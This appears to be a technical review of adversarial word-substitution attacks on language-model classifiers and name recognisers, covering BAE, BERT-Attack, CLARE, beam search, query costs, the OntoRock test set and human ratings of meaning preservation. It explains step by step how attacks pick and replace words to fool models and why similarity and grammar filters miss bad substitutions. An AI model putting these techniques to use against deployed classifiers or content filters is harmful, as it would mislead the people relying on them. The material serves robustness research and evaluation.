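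The changes CLARE made show what the news classifier relied on. Of the words it replaced, 64% were nouns, 17% adjectives and 7% verbs. In a news item about falling sales at Federated Department Stores, it inserted "Apple" before "Stores", and the classifier changed the story's label from business to science and technology.

### BAE against TextFooler

BAE's results were more mixed. When it could only replace words, it lowered a BERT classifier's accuracy less than TextFooler did on six of seven test sets. On sentences from IMDB reviews, for example, accuracy fell to 46% under BAE and 32% under TextFooler. The exception was a set of questions sorted by type, where accuracy fell to 37.2% under BAE and 42.8% under TextFooler.

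Garg and Ramakrishnan suggest that because the classifier shares parameters with BERT, words that BERT predicts may not change the classifier's internal representation of the sentence very much. Their other results fit this explanation. The same replacement-only attack beat TextFooler in 13 of 14 comparisons against two older kinds of neural network that share no parameters with BERT.

BERT-Attack's results fit this explanation less well, because it also used BERT's predictions against BERT classifiers but generally did more damage than TextFooler. BAE's results may differ because it discarded every candidate with the wrong part of speech or a sentence similarity below 0.8. Nobody has separated the two causes in these experiments.

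Three of BAE's test sets, including the one from IMDB, contained only 100 sentences, so each sentence accounts for one percentage point. The gaps of 6 points on the Amazon set and 4 points on the Yelp set could easily be due to chance. BAE's IMDB figures are not comparable with BERT-Attack's, because BAE's sentences average 18 words and BERT-Attack's reviews average 215.

Allowing BAE to insert words as well made it stronger than TextFooler on all seven datasets. The most damaging version usually replaced a word and then inserted another beside it. This reduced accuracy on the IMDB sentences to 16%.

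### How much the ranking contributes

To test the ranking, Li, Ma and colleagues ran BERT-Attack on MNLI, attacking the words in three different orders. MNLI is an inference test set with more varied written and spoken texts than SNLI. The target model's accuracy was 85.1% before the attack.

| Order of words | Accuracy after attack | Words changed |
|---|---|---|
| Most important first | 7.9% | 8.8% |
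| Random | 20.2% | 12.2% |
| Least important first | 27.2% | 15.0% |

The ranking clearly helps fool the model and keep the changes few. But even the worst order removed 58 of the 85 points, so most of the damage came from the replacement words, not the order.

Yoo and colleagues found a smaller effect. They tested three sources of synonyms on three tasks against a BERT classifier, with the same constraints for every search method. Compared with random order, ranking words by deletion raised the attack success rate by less than five points in seven of the nine combinations and lowered it slightly in another. On Yelp reviews with HowNet synonyms, it raised the rate by almost 20 points.

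The designs may explain some of this difference. Yoo and colleagues let the search continue through every word it was allowed to change, so a poor order mostly delayed success. BERT-Attack tries only a fixed share of the words, so a poor order can use up that share on words that have no effect on the target model.

### Beam search

Every method so far is greedy, meaning that it takes the best available change at each step and never goes back. The change that does the most damage now may leave nothing useful to change next, while a slightly weaker one would have led to success two steps later.

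Beam search keeps several partly altered texts alive. With a beam width of b, it works like this:

1. Generate every permitted edit of the original text and keep the b most damaging results.
2. Generate every permitted edit of each of those b texts, pool the results, and again keep the best b.
3. Repeat until one of the texts changes the label or the search reaches its limit.

With b = 1, this becomes a full greedy search, which retests every remaining position after each change. This search is more thorough than the loop in BERT-Attack and BAE, which decides at the start what order to try the words in.

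Liu and colleagues applied beam search to CLARE's three kinds of edit. They also changed the score that guides the search. Earlier methods minimise the correct label's probability, p(y). They minimise its lead over the strongest rival:

gap = p(y) − max p(y′)

where y′ ranges over all the other labels. The prediction changes once the gap is negative. If there are only two labels, the gap equals 2p(y) − 1 and both scores rank edits identically. With three or more they can disagree. In an example from Liu and colleagues, one edit gives the lowest probability for the correct label but leaves it 0.22 ahead of the nearest rival, because the lost probability is split between two wrong labels. Another edit leaves the correct label with a higher probability but a lead of only 0.09. A greedy search fails in this example with either score. A beam of width 2 guided by the gap succeeds, through a first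 edit that neither greedy search would have chosen.

On AG News, widening the beam from 1 to 10 raised the attack success rate by up to 17.6 points. The complete method reached 87.7%, compared with CLARE's 79.1%, and changed about the same share of words. The new score also helped, since the rate without it was 72.1% with a limit of ten edits. With 20 edits allowed, as in CLARE, the rate was 88.1% without the new score and 93.5% with it, so allowing more edits removed much of the difference the score made. Liu and colleagues couldn't try a beam wider than 10 because their graphics card ran out of memory.

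*BeamAttack* (2023) also compares the best texts from the previous round with the new ones, so the search can keep the earlier texts if every new edit makes the attack weaker.

### The cost in queries

Wider searches need many more queries to the target model. Suppose a text has 40 words with ten candidates each, and six changes are enough to fool the model. The ranked loop needs 40 queries for the ranking and at most 400 for the candidates. Full greedy search tests 400 edits in the first round, 390 in the second and so on, for a total of 2,250. A beam search of width 8 also starts with 400 but then extends eight texts in each round, for a total of about 15,200.

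Yoo and colleagues measured the trade-off on a BERT classifier, with candidates from WordNet. The query counts are averages for successful attacks.

| Search | Yelp: success rate | Yelp: queries | Short film reviews: success rate | Short film reviews: queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 53.9% | 118 | 53.4% | 24 |
| Ranked by deletion | 54.3% | 238 | 54.0% | 40 |
| Full greedy | 63.2% | 1,480 | 59.4% | 69 |
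| Beam, width 8 | 67.3% | 9,674 | 65.8% | 303 |

They recommend beam search for texts of a sentence or two, and the ranked loop for texts longer than a few sentences. Beam search also changed the fewest words. On the Yelp reviews, it changed 4.5% of the words on average, about half as many as a ranked search.

CLARE needs many queries for a similar reason, since it tests every surviving candidate for up to three actions at every position. Belde, Ramkumar and Rusert (2025) tested it against DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, in *Overcoming Black-box Attack Inefficiency with Hybrid and Dynamic Select Algorithms*. A successful attack took 8,113 queries on average for an AG News item and 29,460 for an IMDB review. CLARE fooled the model on 97% of the news items and changed 8% of their words. One of their own attacks used only 138 queries, but it fooled the model on just 72% of the news items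 and changed 28% of the words.

Their main aim was to reduce the number of queries used for ranking, which takes one query per word before the program tries any replacements. In one version, the program first removes whole sentences to find the one whose removal hurts the prediction most, then looks for important words there. On IMDB reviews, this reduced the average from 425 queries to 362 against DistilBERT, and the attack succeeded almost as often. Against Llama 3, a large language model, however, this version needed more queries than the ordinary ranking (454 compared with 430).

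Belde and colleagues also replaced their WordNet synonyms with up to five BERT predictions per word, and found no significant gain in success or efficiency. With the ordinary ranking, attacks using either source fooled DistilBERT on 99% of the IMDB reviews. When a search can change any number of words, almost any set of candidates seems enough to fool a model of this kind. A high success rate is therefore weak evidence that masked language models supply better candidates.

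### Texts selected against one model

The loop keeps changes that hurt one particular model, so other models may handle the same texts well. Li, Ma and colleagues tested this by giving the altered texts to models that hadn't been used to select them. The altered IMDB reviews reduced BERT's accuracy to 11.4%, but a larger version of BERT classified 86% of them correctly, and an older kind of neural network 78%. The effect carried over more strongly on MNLI, where the larger BERT got only 43% right, compared with 86.4% on the original sentences.

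How far errors carry over therefore depends on the task, which matters for any fixed test set built with a proxy model.

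## What do altered contexts reveal about named entity recognisers?

In 2021, Lin and colleagues used their RockNER method to build a fixed test set with altered contexts, altered names or both. The six models they tested lost about 5 to 7 points of F1 when the context changed and 29 to 44 points when the names changed. Lin and colleagues concluded that the models memorise names instead of reasoning from the context, but the experiment only weakly supports that explanation.

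### How RockNER alters the context

RockNER starts from OntoNotes, a standard collection of English texts in which annotators have marked each name and its type. It treats each sentence as follows:

1. Hide up to three content words that are not part of a name.
2. Fill the blanks from left to right with words that BERT ranks between 100th and 200th.
3. Repeat this to get several versions of the sentence.
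4. Run the versions through a BLSTM-CRF, the weakest of the six models under test, and keep one that lowers its performance.

Content words are the natural words to change because they carry most of the clues about a name. For example, "married" suggests that a person's name is nearby, while "of" suggests very little.

Lin and colleagues chose the rank band as a compromise between making the context harder and keeping the sentence grammatical. BERT's top predictions would make an easy test because they are the most ordinary wordings, which the models have probably seen in training. Lin and colleagues report no comparison with other bands, and a fixed band suits some blanks much better than others. For example, one OntoNotes sentence contains "I work on the 12th floor of the China World Trade Center". If RockNER hid "floor", a few words such as "level" would fit, but the hundredth prediction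 would probably be nonsense. The paper reports no human check of the altered contexts, so nobody knows how many sentences are broken.

The BLSTM-CRF is an older kind of neural network that processes a sentence in both directions and then picks the most consistent sequence of labels. It learned only from the OntoNotes training sentences, so Lin and colleagues treated a fall in its performance as a sign that a new sentence was unlike the training data. But its performance could also fall because the sentence was ambiguous or made no sense.

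### How RockNER alters the names

To replace a name, RockNER looks it up in Wikidata, a public database of facts, finds a narrow class it belongs to, and picks another member of that class. For example, it could replace "Beijing" with "Bari", since both belong to the class "big city". For people, it combines first, middle and last names at random.

Lin and colleagues also filtered the replacement names by giving the models under test each name without a surrounding sentence and keeping only the names that the models labelled wrongly. This matters for interpreting the results because the names in the test set were chosen to be hard.

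The finished test set, OntoRock, has 8,262 sentences with 7,433 names. RockNER replaced 93% of the names and changed 15,664 context words out of about 153,000 words and punctuation marks, or roughly two per sentence. The share of distinct words in names that also occur in names in the training data fell from 68% in the original test set to 31% in OntoRock. The new names are also longer, which gives a model more chances to get a boundary wrong. Changing only the names adds about 4,900 words to the test file that Lin and colleagues published, an average of 0.7 per replaced name.

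### Results on OntoRock

The table gives F1 on the test set in its original form and in three altered versions.

| Model | Original | New context | New names | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLSTM-CRF | 84.6 | 77.3 | 40.5 | 32.4 |
| spaCy | 87.3 | 81.8 | 43.9 | 40.1 |
| Stanza | 87.9 | 83.0 | 56.1 | 51.7 |
| BERT-CRF | 90.6 | 85.8 | 59.2 | 54.6 |
| Flair | 90.7 | 86.1 | 59.6 | 55.3 |
| RoBERTa-CRF | 92.4 | 87.2 | 63.4 | 58.5 |

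SpaCy, Stanza and Flair are software toolkits with ready-made name finders. BERT-CRF and RoBERTa-CRF add a labelling layer to the two masked language models.

The BLSTM-CRF lost 7.3 points on the new contexts, while the other five models lost between 4.6 and 5.5. Some of its extra loss probably comes from how the contexts were selected, since RockNER kept sentences because they hurt this model. But it was already the weakest model and lost the most on the new names, so it might have had the largest drop on any altered contexts. Repeating the selection with a different proxy model would help separate the two causes. Lin and colleagues give no scores for altered contexts chosen at random, so it is unclear how much the selection added to the other models' losses.

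In most of the extra errors on OntoRock, the model gave a name the wrong type. RoBERTa-CRF found the right boundaries but gave the wrong type for 14.3% of replaced names, compared with 4.5% of unaltered ones. It missed 10.8% of replaced names altogether, compared with 7.1% of unaltered ones. The mistake that increased most was labelling a natural feature or region as a country, city or state.

### Do the models memorise names?

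Lin and colleagues gave the recognisers new names to test whether they used context. They also changed the contexts to test whether the recognisers relied on memorised patterns. Performance fell more with the new names, and Lin and colleagues took this as evidence of memorisation.

However, a small drop in performance on altered contexts doesn't show that a model makes no use of context. RockNER's new contexts are meant to leave each name's type unchanged, so they should still contain usable clues. When "thanked" becomes "blamed", a model will still label Maria Alvarez as a person, whether or not it uses the verb.

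The two changes also differ greatly in size. RockNER replaced nearly all the names, and F1 measures performance on those names. It changed only about two context words per sentence, and these may have been far from any name. When Lin and colleagues replaced 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of the names, F1 fell as the share rose. If the fall is roughly proportional, replacing a fifth of the names would lower RoBERTa-CRF's F1 by about 6 points, close to the 5.2 it lost on the new contexts.

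The filter on names weakens the conclusion further. The models had mislabelled these names when shown them without context, yet RoBERTa-CRF still scored 63.4 on sentences containing them, so the context must often have helped. This is less clear for people's names, which came from a separate procedure, and a bare name is an odd input that may cause errors of its own. But the combined test also suggests that the models use context, since changing the context would not affect a model that ignored it. Once the names were new, changing the context as well lowered RoBERTa-CRF's score by another 4.9 points and the BLSTM-CRF's by another 8.1, a fifth of its remaining score.

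The context often doesn't settle a name's type. In "She loves Florence", Florence could be a city or a person. *Interpretability Analysis for Named Entity Recognition* (2020) describes an experiment in which people had to infer the type of a hidden name from the rest of the sentence. The sample included 200 cases in which a model that used only the context had failed. People got 47 of these right (23.5%). In the rest, a reader would need the name itself, so a model should rely on it too. Replacing the name in such a sentence with an unfamiliar one removes the best evidence of its type.

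Lin and colleagues also found that new names and new contexts caused errors in different places. They measured the overlap by Jaccard similarity, the number of items two sets share divided by the number in at least one of them. The similarity was only 0.04, which they took as a sign that the two attacks expose different weaknesses.

The Jaccard similarity of 0.04 is close to what chance would produce. RoBERTa-CRF's recall fell by 28.1 percentage points with new names and by 4.8 with new contexts. If each set contained only these added errors, and the two sets were independent, 0.281 × 0.048, or 1.3% of names, would be in both sets and 31.6% would be in at least one. The Jaccard similarity would then be 0.013/0.316, which is also 0.04. So the low overlap could simply reflect how few errors the new contexts added.

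A better test of memorisation uses sentences in which the context clearly contradicts what the name suggests. *Robustness of Demonstration-based Learning Under Limited Data Scenario* (2022) gives the example "Obama is located in far southwestern Fukui Prefecture." Obama must be a place here, but a model that relies on the name may label it a person. Researchers call this error name regularity bias.

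*Context-aware Adversarial Training for Name Regularity Bias in Named Entity Recognition* (2021) introduced NRB, a benchmark of such sentences. Its builders started from Wikipedia's disambiguation pages, which list the different things that share a name. They kept a sentence only if a popular named entity recogniser got the name's type wrong and a model that used only the nearby words got it right. In one sentence, the recogniser was 97% confident that "Bromwich" was an organisation, although the context showed it was a person.

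These errors are much better evidence of over-reliance on names than the OntoRock scores are, because the correct answer was available within a few words of the name. But NRB can't show how common the error is in ordinary text, because its builders chose sentences that a name finder had got wrong.

### Searching for each model's weak points

RockNER's new contexts may also cause only small losses because the attack is weak. *Knowledge discovery from patient forums* (Dirkson, 2022) describes a much stronger attack, which first appeared in *Breaking BERT* (2021), written with Suzan Verberne and Wessel Kraaij. The stronger attack runs a new search against every model and builds a separate altered sentence for each name.

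The search adapts TextFooler to names. It replaces context words in order of importance until the recogniser mislabels every word of the name or no context words are left to try. Like TextFooler, it takes substitutes from counter-fitted word vectors, not from a masked language model. It requires a similarity of at least 0.5 between words and 0.8 between sentences. The results therefore show how sensitive the recognisers are to context, but not how well substitutes from a masked language model would expose their weaknesses.

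Dirkson tested BERT on news, social media posts and two sets of biomedical texts. On the biomedical texts, she also tested BioBERT, which is BERT with extra training on biomedical text, and SciBERT, which was trained from scratch on scientific text. The percentages cover only names that the model had labelled correctly before the attack.

| Test set | Model | Wholly wrong | Partly wrong | Context words changed |
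|---|---|---|---|---|
| News (CoNLL-2003) | BERT | 36.3% | 51.0% | 15.6% |
| Social media (W-NUT 2017) | BERT | 42.2% | 51.6% | 13.2% |
| Diseases (NCBI) | BERT | 20.2% | 29.3% | 12.4% |
| | BioBERT | 20.9% | 30.1% | 9.1% |
| | SciBERT | 26.4% | 39.0% | 8.7% |
| Diseases and chemicals (BC5CDR) | BERT | 38.8% | 45.9% | 12.3% |
| | BioBERT | 37.9% | 44.8% | 9.8% |
| | SciBERT | 45.0% | 53.3% | 8.5% |

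"Partly wrong" means the model mislabelled at least half of the name but not all of it. In one example, changing "bought" to "purchased" in "The Republic of China bought flowers" caused the model to mark only "China".

On the news and social media texts, a single replacement was enough in more than three-quarters of cases. The effective replacements were mostly within one or two words of the name and were often verbs. Rare synonyms, such as "salubrious" for "healthy", were especially effective. BERT evidently used the context, but unfamiliar words there easily caused errors.

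BERT-CRF's recall fell from 89.3% to 84.9% on OntoRock's new contexts, a net loss of about 5% of the names it had found before. Under Dirkson's search, BERT got 36.3% of names in news text wholly wrong. The comparison is rough because the texts and measures differ, but the method of choosing which words to change seems to explain much of the gap. When Dirkson removed the importance ranking, the share of wholly wrong names on news fell from 37.3% to 9.5%. RockNER doesn't rank words by importance, so many of its changes probably fall on words the model hardly used.

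Some of Dirkson's altered sentences were poor. In "to vie for top UN post", the program replaced "vie" with "existence" because "vie" is French for "life". Two annotators with a background in linguistics rated the grammar of the news sentences on a five-point scale. One annotator's average fell from 3.51 for original sentences to 3.05 for altered ones, and the other's from 4.34 to 3.68.

Dirkson also replaced the names themselves, trying up to 50 random names of the same type for each one. For 97.5% of names in the news set, at least one replacement caused BERT to make an error. She concluded that the models can't label names from context alone, but the result is compatible with a model that labels most new names correctly. A model that mislabelled just 7% of names, independently of one another, would get at least one of 50 wrong 97% of the time.

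### Which context words matter most

The difference that ranking makes raises the question of which words a tester should change. Chen, Neves and Solorio (2023), in *Context-aware Adversarial Attack on Named Entity Recognition*, compared five ways of choosing them, using a BERT name finder as the target:

- at random;
- by part of speech, taking only content words, as RockNER does;
- by grammatical links to the name;
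- from noun phrases close to the name;
- by gradients, which show how strongly each word interacts with the name inside a BERT model.

They then replaced the chosen words with either WordNet synonyms or words proposed by RoBERTa. Changing five words per sentence lowered F1 by about 10–20%. Choosing words at random or by gradients lowered F1 the most, although random choice reduced sentence similarity more. Choosing words with grammatical links to the name worked well when only a few words changed, which fits Dirkson's finding about nearby verbs.

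Choosing by part of speech was usually the least effective method. This is further evidence that RockNER underestimates how much context matters to these models, although its selection with the BLSTM-CRF may make up for some of the difference.

RoBERTa's words reduced performance much more than WordNet's synonyms did, though they made the sentences only slightly less similar to the originals. However, Chen and colleagues also show that changing the context can change the correct answer. The name "Wilson" refers to a sports equipment company when it appears next to "rackets", but to a person if "guidance" replaces "rackets". Part of the larger drop with RoBERTa's words may therefore come from counting answers as errors when they were correct for the altered sentence.

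Both kinds of replacement reduced performance less on social media posts. Chen and colleagues suggest that these texts are so short and noisy that a model can't rely much on context. Dirkson's search, by contrast, caused BERT to make errors more often on posts from the same collection than on news. A search that tries many substitutes for each name can probably exploit even a weak dependence on context.

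### Large language models

OntoRock's leaderboard lists only the six models from 2021, so it doesn't show how newer systems perform. The closest recent equivalent is RUIE-Bench, which Zhu, Shi and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Towards Robust Universal Information Extraction*. They built it partly because they considered contexts made with BERT often inaccurate or ungrammatical. They hid up to four context words per sentence, had GPT-4 fill the blanks, and checked the results by hand. GPT-4 also replaced names with others of the same type. Unlike Lin and colleagues, they didn't select either kind of change for its effect on a model.

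The name-finding part has 1,000 original sentences from three collections. The table shows F1 for some of the models.

| Model | Original | New context | New names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanza | 80.7 | 77.1 | 70.1 |
| TNER | 83.0 | 78.0 | 73.3 |
| KnowCoder-7B | 87.4 | 81.3 | 76.4 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 60.6 | 59.8 | 57.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Max | 64.0 | 63.8 | 56.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 67.1 | 66.8 | 63.2 |

TNER is a conventional name finder, and KnowCoder-7B is a language model trained specifically to extract information. The last three are general-purpose large language models that received ten worked examples in the prompt. All three now have stronger successors.

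New names still lowered scores more than new contexts did, but the gap was far smaller than in OntoRock. Stanza, which appears in both tests, lost 31.8 points on OntoRock's new names and 10.6 on the new names in this test. Its losses on new contexts were much closer, at 4.9 and 3.6 points. The tests use sentences from different collections, but one would expect this pattern if much of OntoRock's effect came from deliberately choosing names that the models got wrong.

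The 14 general-purpose models tested lost between 0.2 and 2.9 points on the new contexts, less than most of the specialised ones. That suggests they are more robust, but they also scored much lower on the original sentences. Some of their errors there probably come from not following each collection's labelling rules, and changing a few context words wouldn't affect those errors.

In *FLUKE*, Otmakhova, Truong and colleagues (2025) tested older and newer models on sentences with small changes made by GPT-4o and checked by people. They measured how much each sentence's score moved in either direction, so an improvement also counts as instability. Replacing words with synonyms, broader or narrower terms, idioms or invented words moved the scores by 5.0% for BERT, 8.5% for GPT-5 and 9.4% for DeepSeek-R1. Some of this movement may be ordinary variation between runs, because each test had only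 about 100 sentences and DeepSeek-R1's scores moved by at least 8% whatever the change.

Switching to names and cultural references from regions such as Africa and Oceania had a much larger effect, averaging 25.8% across eight models, but in most cases the new names were easier to recognise. Unfamiliar names are evidently not always harder, which is another reason to be careful with results from names that researchers chose because models failed on them.

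Zhan, Wang and Huang (2026), in *Assessment of Generative Named Entity Recognition*, tested memorisation in large language models more directly. They replaced the type labels with arbitrary symbols, such as "B" for a person, and trained eight models on the relabelled data. Average F1 changed by less than 0.2 points, so they concluded that the models do not rely on memorised pairs of names and labels.

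This rules out only a narrow kind of memorisation. A model that had memorised that Albright is a person could learn from the training examples that the label for people is now "B", and would still rely on the name. One error that Zhan and colleagues describe suggests this kind of reliance on names. In "Permian cash prices", a trained Llama model labelled "Permian" as a location, although the labelling rules put adjectives derived from names in a miscellaneous category. Zhan and colleagues attribute this to the model's prior association of the word with a region.

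Even recent models often fail to recognise some names. Pham, Kairouz and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Really Recognize Your Name?*, collected more than 12,000 real names that differ by one letter from the name of a place, organisation, syndrome, mineral or bacterium. They put these names in short texts that would suit either a person or a thing, such as "I managed to find traces of Adomite at the work site." Adomite is a real surname, one letter away from the mineral adamite. GPT-5 recognised 97% of popular first names in these texts, but only 72% of the ambiguous names and 12% of those that resemble minerals.

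People also had trouble with ambiguous names. In a survey of 204 volunteers, respondents recognised 97% of common names but only 66% of a set of ambiguous ones that models often got wrong. The texts were ambiguous by design, so many of the models' errors came from relying on spelling when there was little else to use, rather than from ignoring clear evidence. But the models' predictions also depended on the wording. In every ambiguous category, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave inconsistent answers for at least 10% of the names when the same name appeared in different texts, even though the texts in each category had a similar structure and theme.

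## Do the replacement words keep the meaning?

Preserving meaning matters much more in text classification than in named entity recognition, because the replaced words often determine the label. Most of the replacements BERT proposes change the meaning, and the usual filters let many of them through.

### Why opposites fit the same blank

Take Garg and Ramakrishnan's example, "the food was ___". During training, a program hides a word w and adjusts the model to reduce the loss

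−log p(w | context)

A masked language model's average loss over many texts with the same context is lowest when its probabilities match how often each word fills the blank. Suppose "good" fills the blank in 30% of the texts and "bad" in 10%. The ideal probabilities are then 0.30 and 0.10. The loss doesn't measure whether two words have the same meaning, so a model can minimize it without distinguishing synonyms from opposites.

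Leaving the original word visible doesn't ensure that the replacements keep its meaning, because training doesn't teach the model to rank synonyms right after the original word. Li and colleagues accepted that BERT-Attack's candidates are sometimes antonyms or unrelated words.

### How many suggestions are synonyms?

Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, counted how many candidate replacements were synonyms. For each word that TextFooler had changed in a set of AG News items, they collected 30 candidates from counter-fitted word vectors, 30 from BERT with the word hidden and 30 from BERT with the word visible.

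They then sorted the candidates with WordNet, which lists separate synonyms for each sense of a word. A program worked out which sense each original word had in its sentence. For example, "recommend" has the synonym "commend" when it means praising something, and "urge" when it means pushing for something. In the review "I highly recommend it", only "commend" has the right sense.

| Average number per 30 candidates | Word vectors | BERT, word hidden | BERT, word visible |
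|---|---|---|---|
| Synonyms in the right sense | 0.22 | 0.08 | 0.14 |
| Synonyms in another sense | 1.01 | 0.36 | 0.58 |
| Antonyms | 0 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| Other forms of the same word | 1.55 | 0.57 | 1.19 |
| None of these | 27.22 | 28.93 | 27.99 |

With the original word hidden, BERT supplied an average of 0.08 synonyms with the right sense per list, or about one for every 12 lists, and almost as many antonyms. The average was 0.14 synonyms, or about one for every seven lists, when the word was visible. Chiang and Lee attribute the hidden version to BERT-Attack and the visible version to BAE, but the papers that introduced the two methods describe the opposite, so 0.08 applies to BAE and 0.14 to BERT-Attack.

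These counts probably understate how many replacements keep the meaning, because WordNet was the only standard and nobody judged the 28 or so remaining words. For the headline "Second Private Team Sets Launch Date" in the data, BERT's suggestions for "Sets" when the word was visible included "announces", which fits the story well although WordNet doesn't list it as a synonym of "set". Many other suggestions were useless, such as "helicopter" and "planet" for "Team" when that word was hidden.

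WordNet did worse than BERT in the lexical substitution test by Zhou and colleagues, which also suggests that WordNet misses many good substitutes. But a list with a few good words still contains many bad ones that a search could choose.

The search does choose words from the unclassified group. Chiang and Lee also sorted the 2,380 replacements in a collection of successful BAE attacks on a BERT news classifier, and 89.4% fell into that group. Only 0.9% were synonyms of the original word in the right sense, and 7.7% were other forms of the same word.

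Choosing replacements from a dictionary doesn't guarantee that they keep the meaning either. In attacks generated by Ren and colleagues' method, which uses WordNet synonyms, about 75% of the replacements had the wrong sense and only 20% had the right one.

### Why the filters miss bad replacements

Chiang and Lee tested three common filters on AG News items. The first requires a minimum cosine between the counter-fitted vectors of the old and new words. They measured how well this score separates right-sense synonyms from each kind of bad replacement, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. (The measure is the area under the precision-recall curve, which combines the results for all possible thresholds.)

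The score was 0.980 for antonyms, as expected, because counter-fitting was designed to push antonyms apart. It was only 0.627 for synonyms in the wrong sense, because each word has a single vector for all its senses. It was 0.433, worse than guessing, for other forms of the same word, because "recommends" is closer to "recommend" than most real synonyms are. Raising the threshold therefore tends to remove good synonyms before it removes wrong verb forms.

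Sentence similarity, the second filter, did worse on antonyms. Chiang and Lee replaced between one and ten words per news item and compared each altered text with the original. Antonyms lowered the similarity hardly more than synonyms did. Even random common words left it at roughly 0.80 or higher, and many attacks set their minimum at about 0.85 or lower.

This is probably because the two texts share nearly all their words, and most sentence encoders have had little training on pairs that differ only in one word that changes the meaning. An encoder trained on sentence similarity ratings separated antonyms from synonyms better, but still largely failed to separate correct word senses from incorrect ones.

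Garg and Ramakrishnan had seen a similar failure in BAE. Replacing a word and then inserting another gave higher sentence similarity than replacement alone. But three annotators who judged the sentiment of the altered texts agreed with the original label less often (79–84% of the time across three datasets, compared with 84–85% for replacement alone).

Some programs also compare each altered text with the previous version instead of the original, which lets the meaning drift. TextAttack's version of BAE does this with a minimum cosine similarity of 0.936, stricter than the 0.8 in BAE's paper. A similarity of 0.936 corresponds to an angle of about 20.6 degrees between the two texts' vectors. Three such steps in the same direction add up to about 62 degrees, so the final text could have a similarity to the original of only 0.47.

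The third filter is a grammar checker, LanguageTool, which Morris and colleagues had used in their stricter version of TextFooler. Chiang and Lee took 1,039 news items in which LanguageTool found no errors and changed verbs to the wrong form, as in "IBM to hires even more new workers". They altered an average of 4.37 verbs per item, but the checker found only 0.97 errors per item. This explains some of the odd results of the stricter TextFooler, such as "Recall Voted" for "Recall Vote". High similarity thresholds favour other forms of the same word, and the checker then misses the grammatical mistake. Even a perfect grammar checker would not detect a change in meaning, since a sentence like "the food was bad" is grammatical.

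### How people rated the replacements

In *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* (2021), Hauser, Meng and colleagues asked people whether replacement words preserved the meaning. They ran four attacks against BERT classifiers for AG News and short Yelp reviews, and took 100 replacements from each attack. Paid online workers in the United States and Britain saw the old and new versions of a short passage together, with the changed word highlighted. They rated whether the change preserved the meaning, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). Hauser and colleagues averaged five ratings for each replacement. In a separate test, ten workers rated each pair of words without context.

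| Method | Average without context | Average in context | Rated above 5 in context |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 3.88 | 3.47 | 24% |
| WordNet synonyms (Ren and colleagues) | 3.83 | 2.70 | 13% |
| BERT-Attack | 2.27 | 2.55 | 7% |
| BAE | 1.64 | 1.85 | 3% |

A score of 5 means "somewhat agree". Context raised the scores of the words BERT proposed, as expected, but they still scored lowest. It lowered the scores of the WordNet synonyms most, which fits Chiang and Lee's finding that most WordNet synonyms have the wrong sense. BAE scored lower than BERT-Attack, which also fits, because BAE hides the original word and BERT-Attack leaves it visible.

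Hauser and colleagues highlighted the changes because, like Morris and colleagues, they distrusted similarity ratings of long texts that differ by only a few words. Even with word pairs, many workers in a first trial accepted "good" and "bad" as having the same meaning, so the researchers added a note that fitting the same context was not enough.

Hauser and colleagues may have run weaker versions of BERT-Attack and BAE than the originals. They list no antonym filter for either, although both original papers describe one for sentiment tasks.

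### From single words to whole texts

Most attacks change several words, and one bad replacement can ruin a text. Hauser and colleagues called an altered text valid only if every replacement in it was valid, and estimated the share of valid texts as

P(valid) ≈ Σ p(i) × qⁱ

Here p(i) is the share of successful attacks that changed exactly i words, and q is the share of rated replacements that reached the threshold. This sense of "valid" is stricter than keeping the correct label, because it requires the replacements to keep the meaning.

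For BERT-Attack, q is 0.07 at a threshold of 5, so a text with one replacement has a 7% chance of being valid and a text with two has a 0.5% chance. If a fifth of the attacks changed one word, a fifth changed two and the rest changed more, about 1.5% of the texts would be valid, nearly all of them with one change. Using the actual numbers of changes, Hauser and colleagues estimated that about 4% of TextFooler's successful attacks kept the meaning, compared with under 2% of BERT-Attack's and around 1% of BAE's.

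The formula assumes that replacements in the same text are independent and equally likely to be valid. Hauser and colleagues accept that the replacements are not independent, but argue that this makes their estimates too generous, partly because readers are probably stricter about a text with several changes than about each change alone.

Their other reason is that most of the programs choose the last replacement for its sentence similarity, so it tends to be milder than the earlier ones. Unequal chances do lower the estimate. If two replacements have 12% and 2% chances of being valid, both are valid 0.24% of the time, compared with 0.49% if each has a 7% chance.

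However, this second argument supports the opposite conclusion for texts with only one replacement. That replacement is also the last, so it is probably better than average, and almost the whole estimate comes from these texts. A close synonym may also have been enough to fool the classifier in these cases.

Texts with many changes contribute more replacements to the average, which can hide such a difference. For example, if 50 altered texts had one replacement each and 50 had ten, a 7% validity rate would mean about 38 of the 550 replacements were valid. In the extreme case, all 38 could be in the texts with one change, so 38% of the texts would be valid, while the formula gives 3.5%. The real error is probably much smaller, but it could go in either direction. The samples were also small. BAE had 3 valid replacements out of 100, so the true share could easily be anywhere from 1% to 8%.

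One test that used ratings of whole texts instead of the formula gave a milder result for BAE. Chiang and Lee (2023), in *Can Large Language Models Be an Alternative to Human Evaluation?*, had three English teachers compare 100 original and altered news items for each attack. The teachers rated from 1 to 5 whether the meaning survived, and their ratings averaged 3.02 for BAE, 1.88 for TextFooler and 1.85 for the WordNet method.

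This reverses the order Hauser and colleagues found. The number of changes may explain the reversal, since TextFooler altered about nine of the 39 words in an average news item, and BAE probably altered far fewer. Several mediocre replacements can damage a text more than one or two bad ones. But 3.02 is only a neutral rating. ChatGPT, which answered the same question in early 2023, rated BAE higher, at 3.71.

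The attack's settings also affect how often the meaning survives. *PromptRobust* (2023) tuned its attacks to preserve the meaning of prompts for large language models, and five volunteers accepted at least 85% of the altered prompts they checked. The estimates of 1% and 2% are therefore specific to the programs and settings tested. They are also rough, but the ratings leave little doubt that most of the replacements from those programs changed the meaning.

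### Requiring similar words

Hauser and colleagues then required the old and new words to have a cosine similarity of at least 0.5 in the counter-fitted vectors. BERT-Attack's success rate fell from 79.43% to 20.72% on AG News and from 93.47% to 49.53% on Yelp. BAE's fell from 14.27% to 0.32% on AG News and from 31.50% to 0.41% on Yelp, because hardly any words met both this requirement and BAE's strict sentence-similarity threshold.

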